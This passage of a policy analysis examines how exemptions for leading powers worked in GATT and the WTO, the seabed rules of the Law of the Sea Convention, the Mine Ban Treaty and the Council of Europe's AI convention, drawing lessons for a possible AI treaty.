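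The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Congressional Questions on LNG Exports Could Impact the Jones Act* explains that the United States would lose the exemption if it changed the law in a way that took it further from GATT's rules. Congress can therefore keep the old protection but would risk the exemption by expanding it. Negotiators could copy this limit for exemptions in an AI treaty.

In March 2026 the American government suspended the Jones Act for 60 days to ease energy shortages, according to *Jones Act Shipping Rules Relaxed Under New 60-Day Waiver* (Rousell, Duffy and Silcher, 2026). The suspension let in foreign ships, but the United States kept the right to exclude them again.

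| Exemption | What was at risk without it | Who paid | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather clause | A quick start to the tariff cuts | Exporters facing old laws | 1948 to 1995 | The WTO's founding treaty |
| Farm waiver | American entry into a new trade body, which failed anyway | Foreign farmers, especially dairy and sugar producers | 1955 to 1995 | A farm deal covering all members |
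| Textile quotas | Support in Congress for wider tariff cuts | Developing countries and shoppers | 1961 to 2004 | A ten-year phase-out |
| Coastal shipping | The legal position of the Jones Act | Foreign shipyards and American shippers | Since 1995 in its present form | Nothing so far |

### Equal votes and unequal power

GATT and the WTO have usually made decisions by consensus, which means a proposal passes if no member at the meeting objects. In theory, any small state could therefore block an agreement that harmed it.

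*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) explains why this happened less often than the rule would suggest. In what Steinberg calls law-based bargaining, states rely on their formal rights, and the result leaves everyone better off by roughly similar amounts. In power-based bargaining, they use advantages from outside the rules, such as control over access to a large market. The result is lopsided and may leave some states worse off, even though none of them objected.

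Steinberg finds that trade rounds began with law-based bargaining and ended with power-based bargaining. The large economies could respect everyone's veto at the start because launching a round committed nobody to a particular result, whereas closing one created binding law. In between, the United States and the European Community largely controlled what went into the drafts.

The end of the Uruguay Round is the clearest case. Many developing countries had opposed parts of the package, especially on intellectual property, and would have preferred to choose which agreements to join. The United States and the European Community insisted that WTO members accept nearly all of the package. They then planned to leave GATT, which would end their commitments under it to any country that did not join the WTO.

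A country that refused the package would therefore have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Provisional members could also withdraw easily, on sixty days' notice. The two largest traders had no special right to decide, but they removed the option of keeping the old arrangement, which is very close to the go-it-alone power that Gruber describes.

Steinberg calls the consensus system organised hypocrisy because states are equal in principle, but powerful states use it to learn what others will tolerate. If he is right, a leading state doesn't need a written veto or extra votes to control a treaty's terms.

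### Where trade grew

The other members would have gained much more than they lost from the exemptions if these kept the United States in a system that greatly increased trade. Economists disagree about how much the system increased trade. In *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), Andrew Rose examined trade between 175 countries over about fifty years and found little evidence that members traded differently from outsiders.

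Rose used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language. If two members trade more than the model predicts, membership may be the reason.

Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei (2007) used a different version in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly*. A country's trade with one partner depends partly on its barriers to all the others, so they controlled for features of each importing and exporting country that affect all of its trade. They also separated rich members from developing ones, and industries that GATT had opened from those it had left protected.

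"The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly" estimated that GATT and the WTO had increased world trade by about 120 per cent, or roughly $8 trillion in 2000 alone. The gains went mainly to industrial countries, which had participated more actively in cutting tariffs. Two countries traded more when both had opened their markets than when only one had. Industries that stayed protected, such as farming and clothing, saw no comparable increase.

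The dispute is narrower than it appears from the headline results. Subramanian and Wei accept, as The Economist (2005) points out, that the system demanded too little of its poorer members and neglected agriculture and textiles. Rose's summary was "if you ignore its many failures, the GATT/WTO has been successful".

Governments tend to exempt the industries where they expect the most new imports, so the exemptions may have prevented a good deal of trade. But the study compares members with outsiders, so it cannot show what would have happened without the exemptions. If the American Congress would otherwise have abandoned GATT, part of the $8 trillion is due to the exemptions, but if Congress would have accepted equal rules after some complaint, the exemptions reduced trade in food and clothing for no benefit.

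### Lighter duties for developing countries, heavier ones for China

GATT also gave special rights to weaker states. At the 1955 meeting in Washington, Brown reported general agreement that looser rules were needed to keep developing countries in GATT. They received slightly more freedom to withdraw tariff promises and to protect new industries with quotas. Later agreements extended these privileges, now known as special and differential treatment.

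*China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, by the Swedish trade adviser Hannes Lenk, lists the main benefits of this treatment as longer deadlines, smaller commitments and help with carrying out the rules. The WTO has no legal definition of a developing country, so members decide for themselves whether they qualify. This avoids arguments over who qualifies but provides no test for when a country should give up the benefits. Subramanian and Wei's results suggest that being excused from tariff cuts may not have helped countries, because the members that made fewer cuts gained less trade.

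China called itself a developing country when it joined the WTO in December 2001, but in several respects it accepted heavier duties than existing members:

- For twelve years, other members could restrict a Chinese product that caused "market disruption", the idea the United States had brought to GATT in 1959. They had to show less harm than the ordinary rules required.
- Until the end of 2008, they could bring back limits on Chinese textiles. The United States and the European Union did so soon after the worldwide quotas ended.
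- For fifteen years, they could disregard Chinese prices when calculating anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold abroad too cheaply.
- China had to abolish most export taxes, although GATT does not generally ban them.

China probably accepted these terms because its alternative to joining the WTO was poor. It already had normal access to the American market, but Congress could challenge that access every year, and membership made it much more secure. A rising power therefore joined on worse terms than the established powers, even though the agreement's formal principle was equal treatment.

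Most of the extra burdens had expiry dates, and the limits on textiles and other surging imports ended on schedule. The anti-dumping rule caused more trouble because the United States and the European Union continued to reject Chinese prices in many cases after the fifteen years were over. China let its legal challenge against the European Union lapse.

China's lighter duties had no expiry date, and they became harder to defend as its economy grew. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025) says the privilege had irritated the United States. Kanth's *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status* (2025) reports that China kept its developing-country status and its existing rights.

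This is a rare case of a state limiting its own special right after becoming more powerful. The state gave up fairly little, since it kept its existing benefits and the WTO was completing few new agreements. But the concession removed an argument that other large economies could use to avoid new commitments.

### American compliance after the exemptions

Under GATT, a government could block a panel or refuse to accept its ruling. The WTO removed this veto, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Either side can appeal to a standing Appellate Body first.

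The United States accepted this system for about two decades, though not in every case. President George W. Bush lifted steel tariffs in 2003 after losing a case and facing European retaliation. But in a dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States paid Brazil to hold off retaliation while most of the subsidies continued. Membership also had broad support in the House of Representatives, which rejected proposals to withdraw approval of the WTO by 338 votes to 86 in 2005 and by a wider margin in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

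The WTO appoints the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States began blocking replacements in 2017, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a case. A state that loses a dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. American officials said the judges had invented obligations that members never accepted and had ignored their deadlines. Several members, including the European Union and China, set up a substitute appeals system that the United States did not join.

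In talks on restoring the system, the United States made it a central issue whether WTO judges may review a government's use of the exception for "essential security interests", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*. If they may not, a state could exempt almost any tariff by calling it a security measure. WTO panels rejected that defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

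In April 2025 President Trump imposed a tariff of 10 per cent on most imports and announced higher rates for dozens of countries. These tariffs violated both of GATT's central promises, because they exceeded the ceilings the United States had agreed to and treated members differently. The American Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind them did not authorise tariffs. This ruling under American law restrained the government more than the WTO could, though the administration responded with a temporary worldwide tariff under another law.

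Four decades of exemptions therefore did not secure lasting compliance from the United States, which received most of them. They may have kept it participating for a long period, during which it cut its tariffs and promoted further trade rounds. Supporters of special rights could also argue that the United States stayed committed to the rules only while it had the exemptions, since the worst breaches came after most of them had ended.

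The timing only weakly supports that argument. The farm waiver ended 22 years before the United States began blocking replacement judges, and the main American complaints concerned anti-dumping duties and competition from China, not farm quotas or old domestic laws. The loss of the power to block rulings seems a better explanation, and every GATT member had held that power.

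## Seabed mining and landmines: two treaties the United States did not join

In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed-mining rules of the Law of the Sea Convention, largely to satisfy the United States. In 1997 the states negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty refused the changes the United States wanted. The United States joined neither treaty, though the seabed concessions helped bring in most of the other industrial countries.

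### What the United States objected to in 1982

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers almost everything governments do at sea, from navigation to fishing. President Ronald Reagan accepted most of it but objected to Part XI, the rules for minerals on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Part XI calls these minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts a new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, in charge of them. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of similar value. The Authority would let the company mine one and would reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining business run by the Authority.

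In January 1982 Reagan listed the changes he wanted, including no compulsory transfer of private technology and a larger say for the countries with the most at stake. He also wanted a treaty the Senate was likely to approve. The negotiators made some changes, but not enough for him. In April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, and the United States voted against it. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign.

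The United States had a good alternative to joining the convention. In 1980 Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allows the government to license companies to mine the international seabed. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, and claimed the 200-mile economic zone that the convention allows. The country thus got many of the convention's benefits without joining.

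### How the 1994 agreement answered the objections

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) reports that 61 states had ratified the convention by July 1994, nearly all of them developing countries. It was due to take effect that November, but few of its members could afford to run the Authority or mine the seabed. Mining also looked much less profitable than it had in the 1970s, so developing countries had less to lose by compromising. After four years of informal talks, governments agreed on a second treaty that overrides much of Part XI, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. The agreement cites "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches" as one reason.

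| Issue | 1982 rule | 1994 change |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mining companies had to supply the Enterprise with technology on commercial terms if it could not buy it elsewhere | No forced transfer; the Enterprise and developing countries use the open market or joint ventures |
| Funding | Members had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine | No such duty |
| Production | Limits protected countries that mine the same metals on land | No limits; GATT's trade rules apply |
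| Changes to the mining system | A review conference could eventually impose changes that three-quarters of members had ratified | The council must first approve any amendment by consensus |
| Council votes | Western states had too few seats to block most decisions | Small groups of states can block decisions |

The Authority's council has 36 members. Four are large consumers or importers of the minerals, four are the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four are exporters. Another six are developing countries with particular interests, and the other eighteen seats mainly balance the regions. Each group of four is a chamber, and the developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. If the council cannot reach consensus on an important question, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and it still fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it.

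Three states in a group of four can therefore defeat the other 33. The United States would need only two of the other large consumers to join it. The rules also make it hard to refuse a mining company. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber.

The agreement also guarantees one of the seats for large consumers to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994. Only the United States can ever qualify, so the agreement gives it a special right without naming it. Because amendments to the mining rules need consensus in the council, the seat would let the United States veto them. The 1982 text had reserved a seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, which today would probably be China. The negotiators replaced this criterion, which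 different countries could meet over time, with one tied to a fixed date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done with nuclear tests.

### Signature without ratification

The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention that October. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, did not take them up. The committee approved the convention under later chairmen, by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. Another attempt ended in 2012 when 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to defeat a treaty if all 100 vote.

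By then the 1994 changes had dealt with most of Reagan's complaints. Opponents now objected mainly to other parts of the convention, such as its compulsory settlement of disputes and the payments it requires for oil and gas from the outer continental shelf. Many also distrusted the idea of any international body controlling seabed minerals, so more council seats would not have satisfied them.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under the 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. It had been exploring the Pacific seabed under contracts with the Authority that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. Applying under American law let it seek permission to mine without waiting for the Authority to finish its delayed rules for commercial mining.

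The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has since moved several forward. In June 2026 a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said that NOAA had found its Pacific application in "substantial compliance" with the rules (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). NOAA then certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued on 30 September because NOAA had not released the supporting documents, according to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

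In early November the company still had neither its exploration licence nor its commercial mining permit. It expected NOAA to decide on both by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The government awarded its first exploration leases that month, but these cover American federal waters, where the government does not need the Authority's consent. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

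The American government says that mining the international seabed is a freedom open to any state that has not agreed to limit it. The Authority and many of its members say that nobody may mine there without its approval. The convention gives members one practical means of pressure by forbidding them to recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside the system. This could matter to a company that needs ships, refineries or customers in member countries.

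### What the seabed concessions achieved

Before the 1994 agreement, most industrial countries had stayed out of the convention. Germany and Australia joined within months, followed over the next four years by Italy, France, Japan, Britain, Russia, China and the European Community. Canada joined in 2003. A United Nations status list shows 151 parties to the agreement. Australia had told the UN General Assembly that the agreement would create the conditions for universal participation (*General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting*, 1994), and the United States is now the only real exception among the large industrial economies.

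Some of these countries might have joined anyway, since the convention also settled their fishing zones and navigation rights. But Britain and West Germany had refused to sign in 1982 because of Part XI, and both joined after it changed, probably because of the concessions. The United States, which had pressed hardest for the concessions, still did not join.

The seat for the United States cannot explain why Germany or Japan joined. Most of the other changes applied to every member, and the blocking power went to groups whose membership can change. The case therefore better supports changing the terms that leading states dislike than giving one of them a privilege.

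Developing countries lost out from these changes, mainly by giving up the promise of technology and money for the Enterprise. The loss has been small so far because nobody has mined the international seabed commercially. It could grow if mining becomes profitable, and the United States would then have helped to weaken the rules for everyone while remaining free to ignore them. GATT's members made a similar mistake in 1955, when they granted the farm waiver before Congress had approved the trade body they wanted in return.

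### The demands at Oslo

The campaign to ban antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, left no time for a long effort to win over the United States. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to agree on a complete ban by the end of 1997. The United States preferred to work through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which included Russia and China but could not agree to start negotiations. The United States joined the Canadian-led process only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final conference in Oslo.

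The American delegation brought five amendments and insisted on the whole package, according to the Institute for Policy Studies:

- an exception for mines in Korea;
- a waiver for "mixed" systems, which scatter antipersonnel mines among antitank mines to protect them;
- an optional delay of nine years;
- a clause that would let a state opt out;
- permission to sign with reservations.

*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) describes the opt-out as a right to withdraw if attacked, which would have released a state from the ban when its army most wanted mines. The Spokesman-Review calculated that the delay, added to a ten-year phase-out already in the treaty, could have postponed compliance by up to 19 years.

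In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) defended the demands on military grounds. The United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea, facing a North Korean army of a million 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived, and that the mines in Korea were in marked areas with no civilians. He also thought it unfair that the treaty permitted other countries' antitank systems but not the American ones.

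On paper, most of these demands would have given every member the same rights. Only the Korean exception was tied to a place, and it would have covered very few armies. The treaty allows devices that stop people from tampering with an antitank mine. In its request for mixed systems, the United States wanted the definition of these devices to include antipersonnel mines placed "near" an antitank mine. One negotiator compared that to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

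### Why the other states refused

Leklem explains in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that any change to the draft needed the support of two-thirds of the delegations. African states made up about a third of the 90 full participants. Several of them, including Angola and Mozambique, had some of the world's worst minefields, and the African states stayed united behind an immediate ban without exceptions. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, and Japan favoured a delay, but they were too few to change the draft. The Americans withdrew on the last working day, before a vote they expected to lose.

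The refusal also made sense. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban soon, so weakening the text for the United States would still have left out two of the largest producers. It would have been hard to limit an exception to one country. Venezuela wanted to use mines in "exceptional situations", and Kuwait complained that the treaty neglected the security of states that needed mines.

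Some participants doubted that the United States was ready to sign. An organiser of the American campaign for the treaty told The Spokesman-Review that the government had never offered anything acceptable and probably knew it. Canada's prime minister called Clinton late in the talks to explore a deal in which the United States would drop all its demands except a long delay, but the strongest supporters of the ban denounced the idea. Axworthy said afterwards that they "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association.

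If the United States had been allowed to join with an exception for Korea, it would have accepted a legal ban on using these mines elsewhere, and a later president would have had to withdraw from the treaty to change that. Whether this would have justified weakening the treaty depends on whether the Senate would have approved it and on how many other exceptions would have followed.

### Wide membership and American restraint

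In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty (Arms Control Association, *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*). It took effect in March 1999, and by 2025 it had 166 members. Ninety-four of them had finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Compliance was good but incomplete. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiles by more than a decade, and there were growing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines.

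The United States followed part of the treaty without joining it. On the day he rejected the treaty, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that American forces could stop using antipersonnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003, and in Korea by 2006. The 2006 date matched the nine-year delay he had failed to get at Oslo. Later governments did not keep to these targets, but the Stimson Center says that after 1991 American forces used only one antipersonnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

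The treaty does not fully explain American restraint on landmines, since the United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and Clinton had restricted long-lasting ones in 1996. Still, a policy that depends on each president is easier to reverse than a treaty. In 2014 the government announced that it would stop producing or acquiring the mines, though Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that it could still use its stockpile of three million. In 2020 the first Trump administration lifted the limits on where commanders could use self-destructing mines. President Biden restored the limits in 2022, then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

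On 2 December 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2025), rescinded Biden's policy. Commanders may again use antipersonnel mines anywhere in "exceptional circumstances". The interim rules still require every mine to self-destruct within 30 days, which excludes the long-lasting mines that cause most of the harm to civilians.

In March 2026, four munitions experts identified American antitank mines in photographs from a residential area near Shiraz in Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American forces had apparently last used landmines more than two decades earlier. The treaty allows antitank mines, but these came from Gator, an air-dropped system that mixes antitank and antipersonnel mines, the kind of system the Americans had tried to protect at Oslo. In a letter to the defence secretary, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026),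 Human Rights Watch asked whether the aircraft had dropped antipersonnel mines as well.

Korea also mattered less to the decision than Clinton had suggested. The Stimson Center points out that the United States has handed its mines there to South Korean forces, which removes its stated need for an exception, yet it still has not joined. Joining could complicate joint operations, because members may not help anyone else use the mines, but successive U.S. governments have clearly had other reasons for staying out.

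### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland followed in early 2026. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Now that these five have left and a few other states have joined, the treaty binds 162 states, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

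The withdrawals show that equal terms do not guarantee lasting compliance. The five states had accepted the same duties as everyone else and kept them for years, but withdrew when their view of the danger changed. A special right for the United States would not have prevented this, since they feared Russia.

They may have left sooner because of the exit clause. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A government that expects an invasion therefore has to leave early. Ukraine did not, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the other members say is not allowed. The American opt-out would have let Ukraine leave lawfully and might have persuaded some of its neighbours to stay until they were attacked, but it would also have made the ban weakest in wartime.

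### Thirty-four senators

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it, even when the president, the armed forces and the other 66 senators support it. The Law of the Sea Convention failed despite having roughly that much support. No president signed the Mine Ban Treaty, so it never reached the Senate, but it would have needed the same two-thirds vote.

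Foreign governments negotiate with the president's officials, who can say what would satisfy the administration but cannot promise 67 Senate votes. A special right also addresses some senators' objections better than others. A guaranteed council seat might win over a senator who fears that the United States would be outvoted, but not one who rejects the whole organisation.

The Senate does approve some agreements that apply equally to all members. In April 1997, five months before the Oslo conference, it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member, by 74 votes to 26. Clinton won the vote after negotiating at length with Republican senators and accepting 28 conditions, most of which concerned how the United States would interpret and apply the treaty. Assurances like these can burden other members less than a new privilege would, though some conditions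 also weaken inspections.

The United States can also join an agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did with the WTO. This is easier in principle because it needs only a majority in each house, but 41 senators can usually block an ordinary bill unless Congress has agreed on a faster procedure. Presidents can make some agreements alone, but a successor can usually abandon these just as easily.

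Two treaties, both missing the same country, are too little evidence to conclude that special rights never work. The United States could do well outside both, and it might value an AI agreement more if it feared what China would build without one. Still, the seabed case shows that satisfying an American government's stated objections may not be enough to get the country to join. The landmine case shows that a treaty can achieve a great deal without the leading power, but Clinton could plausibly say that American mines were not the main cause of the casualties. Neither the United States nor China could say the same of its own AI systems and the risks from the most capable AI.

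An AI treaty could avoid part of the seabed problem if special rights took effect only after the state seeking them had ratified. The other members could apply the same condition to changes in the general rules, which the 1994 agreement did not do. A harder problem is that the two frontier states ratify treaties very differently. In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties, and it does not normally defy the party leadership that negotiated them. Chinese negotiators can therefore usually get what they sign ratified, while their American counterparts may have to come back and ask for more concessions.

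## Exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States got the rules on private companies loosened before it signed, so the convention is an early test of whether exemptions can bring a leading AI power into an AI agreement. So far, the United States has not ratified it.

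The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. Its AI convention requires governments to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, keep records on systems that could seriously affect people's rights, give those people a way to complain, and set up independent oversight. It does not limit training compute or ban any type of model.

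### Who negotiated

A committee of the member states drafted the convention between 2022 and March 2024. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Israel, Australia and the Holy See. These states had no vote. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and China did not take part.

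The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, according to interviews in Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly to help in its rivalry with China. But Congress had not settled its own approach to AI, and American negotiators did not want to promise rules for companies before the United States had such rules itself. They therefore tried to limit the treaty to government use.

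The Commission had a similar problem at first, because the EU was still writing its AI Act. Its officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Once the AI Act was nearly finished, the EU could accept a looser treaty, since its own law would bind companies in its market whatever the convention required.

The United States also asked that drafting take place in closed meetings of potential signatories, and the committee agreed, as Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) reports. The 68 civil society and industry representatives with observer status could attend the plenary sessions but not these meetings.

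### How the scope changed

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) covered AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The only general exclusion was for national defence. The draft also banned some practices, such as social scoring that cuts people off from essential services. Under the final text, each government decides whether any use of AI needs a ban.

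The next three drafts are the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), its *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and a December text (Council of Europe, 2023) that sets out alternative versions of the scope article.

| Text | Private companies | National defence | National security | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered | Excluded | A reason to restrict some procedural rights | No exemption |
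| January 2023 | Covered | Excluded | No general exemption | No exemption |
| July 2023 | Covered | A reason for restrictions that other law already allowed | A reason for restrictions that other law already allowed | Excluded unless testing or use could interfere with rights |
| December 2023 | Three rival versions | Exclusion proposed | Four rival versions | Several rival versions |
| Final text, 2024 | Each government chooses how to address the risks | Excluded | Governments need not apply the convention | Excluded before release, unless testing could interfere with rights |

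The United States pushed to exempt private companies, with support from Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan. In mid-2023 the American delegation proposed an opt-in, under which the convention would apply only to public bodies unless a government declared that it also covered companies. The European Commission later offered an opt-out, under which companies would be covered unless a government declared otherwise. Either system would let a government exempt its companies, but the opt-out would require a public declaration. Euractiv noted that the opt-in would spare governments the embarrassment of making one.

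Talks stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the same five governments threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The committee reached a compromise on 14 March after bargaining mainly between the Commission and the American delegation, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*.

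The other exemptions are harder to attribute to the United States. The first draft already excluded national defence, and the final wording of that exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The December draft contains four versions of the national security clause but does not identify the governments behind them. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the Commission wanted allowances for research and supported some other exclusions. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

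### What Article 3 leaves out

The convention's final scope article (Council of Europe, 2024) fully covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

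This is stricter than the American opt-in, because no government may ignore its companies. But according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a government may not need a new law and can use voluntary measures. A government can also change its declaration at any time, in either direction. It could therefore comply largely by encouraging companies to keep their promises.

The article excludes defence from the convention entirely. For national security, a government is "not required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that it still respects international law and democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary police work and civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. The convention gives no court the power to decide whether a government has stretched the term "national security". Governments settle disputes by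 negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

The research exemption covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can therefore train a very large model without the convention applying. Once released, the system and its design should in principle comply, so for many systems the exemption only delays the duties. The exemption matters more to people who worry about what a powerful model could do before its release. The text is also unclear on whether a model that a company uses only internally counts as available for use.

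### Equal in form, unequal in effect

Every party can use these exemptions, so they are not special rights in the strict sense. But a state with large AI companies and a large military AI programme gains more from a right to leave out companies or armed forces.

Suppose state A has 1,000 AI systems that could affect people's rights. Public bodies run 100 of them for civilian purposes, private companies run 700, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies run 200. State B has 100 such systems, of which 70 are public, 25 private and 5 military. Both states choose "other appropriate measures" for companies and exclude all defence and security systems. The convention's main duties then apply to 10% of A's systems and 70% of B's, although both signed the same text and made the same choices.

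GATT's exemption for existing laws worked in much the same way, since it most benefited countries that already had protectionist laws. The AI convention has a second source of inequality, because security activities must still respect "applicable international law", and different law applies to different states. Members of the Council of Europe are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, while the United States is outside that court's jurisdiction and is not a party to the American Convention on Human Rights. The same clause therefore leaves American agencies under weaker international supervision than British ones.

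Governments can still regulate foreign companies in their own markets. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's duties to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including American ones. A small country has the same legal power, but a large AI company could leave its market more easily than the EU's. People in small countries may therefore depend more on rules in the company's home country, where the exemption leaves the government free to do little.

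Two other clauses favour particular kinds of state. EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, a special right for a named group, but they must still respect the convention's purpose. A federal state may limit its duties to fit the division of powers between its central and regional governments. This is the only reservation the convention allows. It would suit the United States, although other federations can use it too.

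Giving every party the same exemptions has the practical advantage of not fixing today's ranking of AI powers in law. A country that builds a strong AI industry later will get the full benefit of the exemptions without an amendment, whereas India could not become a recognised nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemptions could still be hard to remove, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Any party that benefits from the national security clause could therefore keep it in place for everyone by refusing to accept its removal.

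The rules on joining are less equal. States that took part in the negotiations can sign and ratify at any time, but other states outside the Council of Europe need an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. If the United States ratified first, it could block China from joining.

### One ratification

The convention had 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). They are the EU, fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

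The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it, so it still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect before April 2027.

Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's main duties to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. Ukraine is not a leading AI power, so the states with the biggest companies are not the only ones that want this flexibility.

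The Biden administration signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The status list shows no American ratification, declaration about companies or withdrawal. Under President Trump, the United States declined in February 2025 to sign even the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit, so ratification during his term seems unlikely.

### Was the narrower treaty worth it?

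Defenders of the compromise argue that a modest treaty with the leading AI states does more good than a demanding one without them. Germany, France, Spain, several other EU countries and the European Commission put broad membership ahead of an ambitious text, according to Hoxtell. The Council of Europe also had some reason to hope the United States would join, because it had ratified the Council's convention on cybercrime in 2006. A framework treaty can also be expanded over time, and the drafters expected that governments that chose other measures for companies would change their approach as their domestic rules developed.

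The EU had less to lose from this compromise than some other participants because its AI Act would apply regardless of the convention's terms. The weaker rules on companies mattered more to people in countries without a similar law.

The critics included bodies inside the European institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, had staff in the EU's negotiating delegation. It still called the draft a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework", as CADE reports. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe unanimously warned that treating companies differently "creates a significant loophole". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked the negotiators to reconsider the national security exemption and the near-total exclusion of the private sector, according to ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts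 first AI treaty* (2024).

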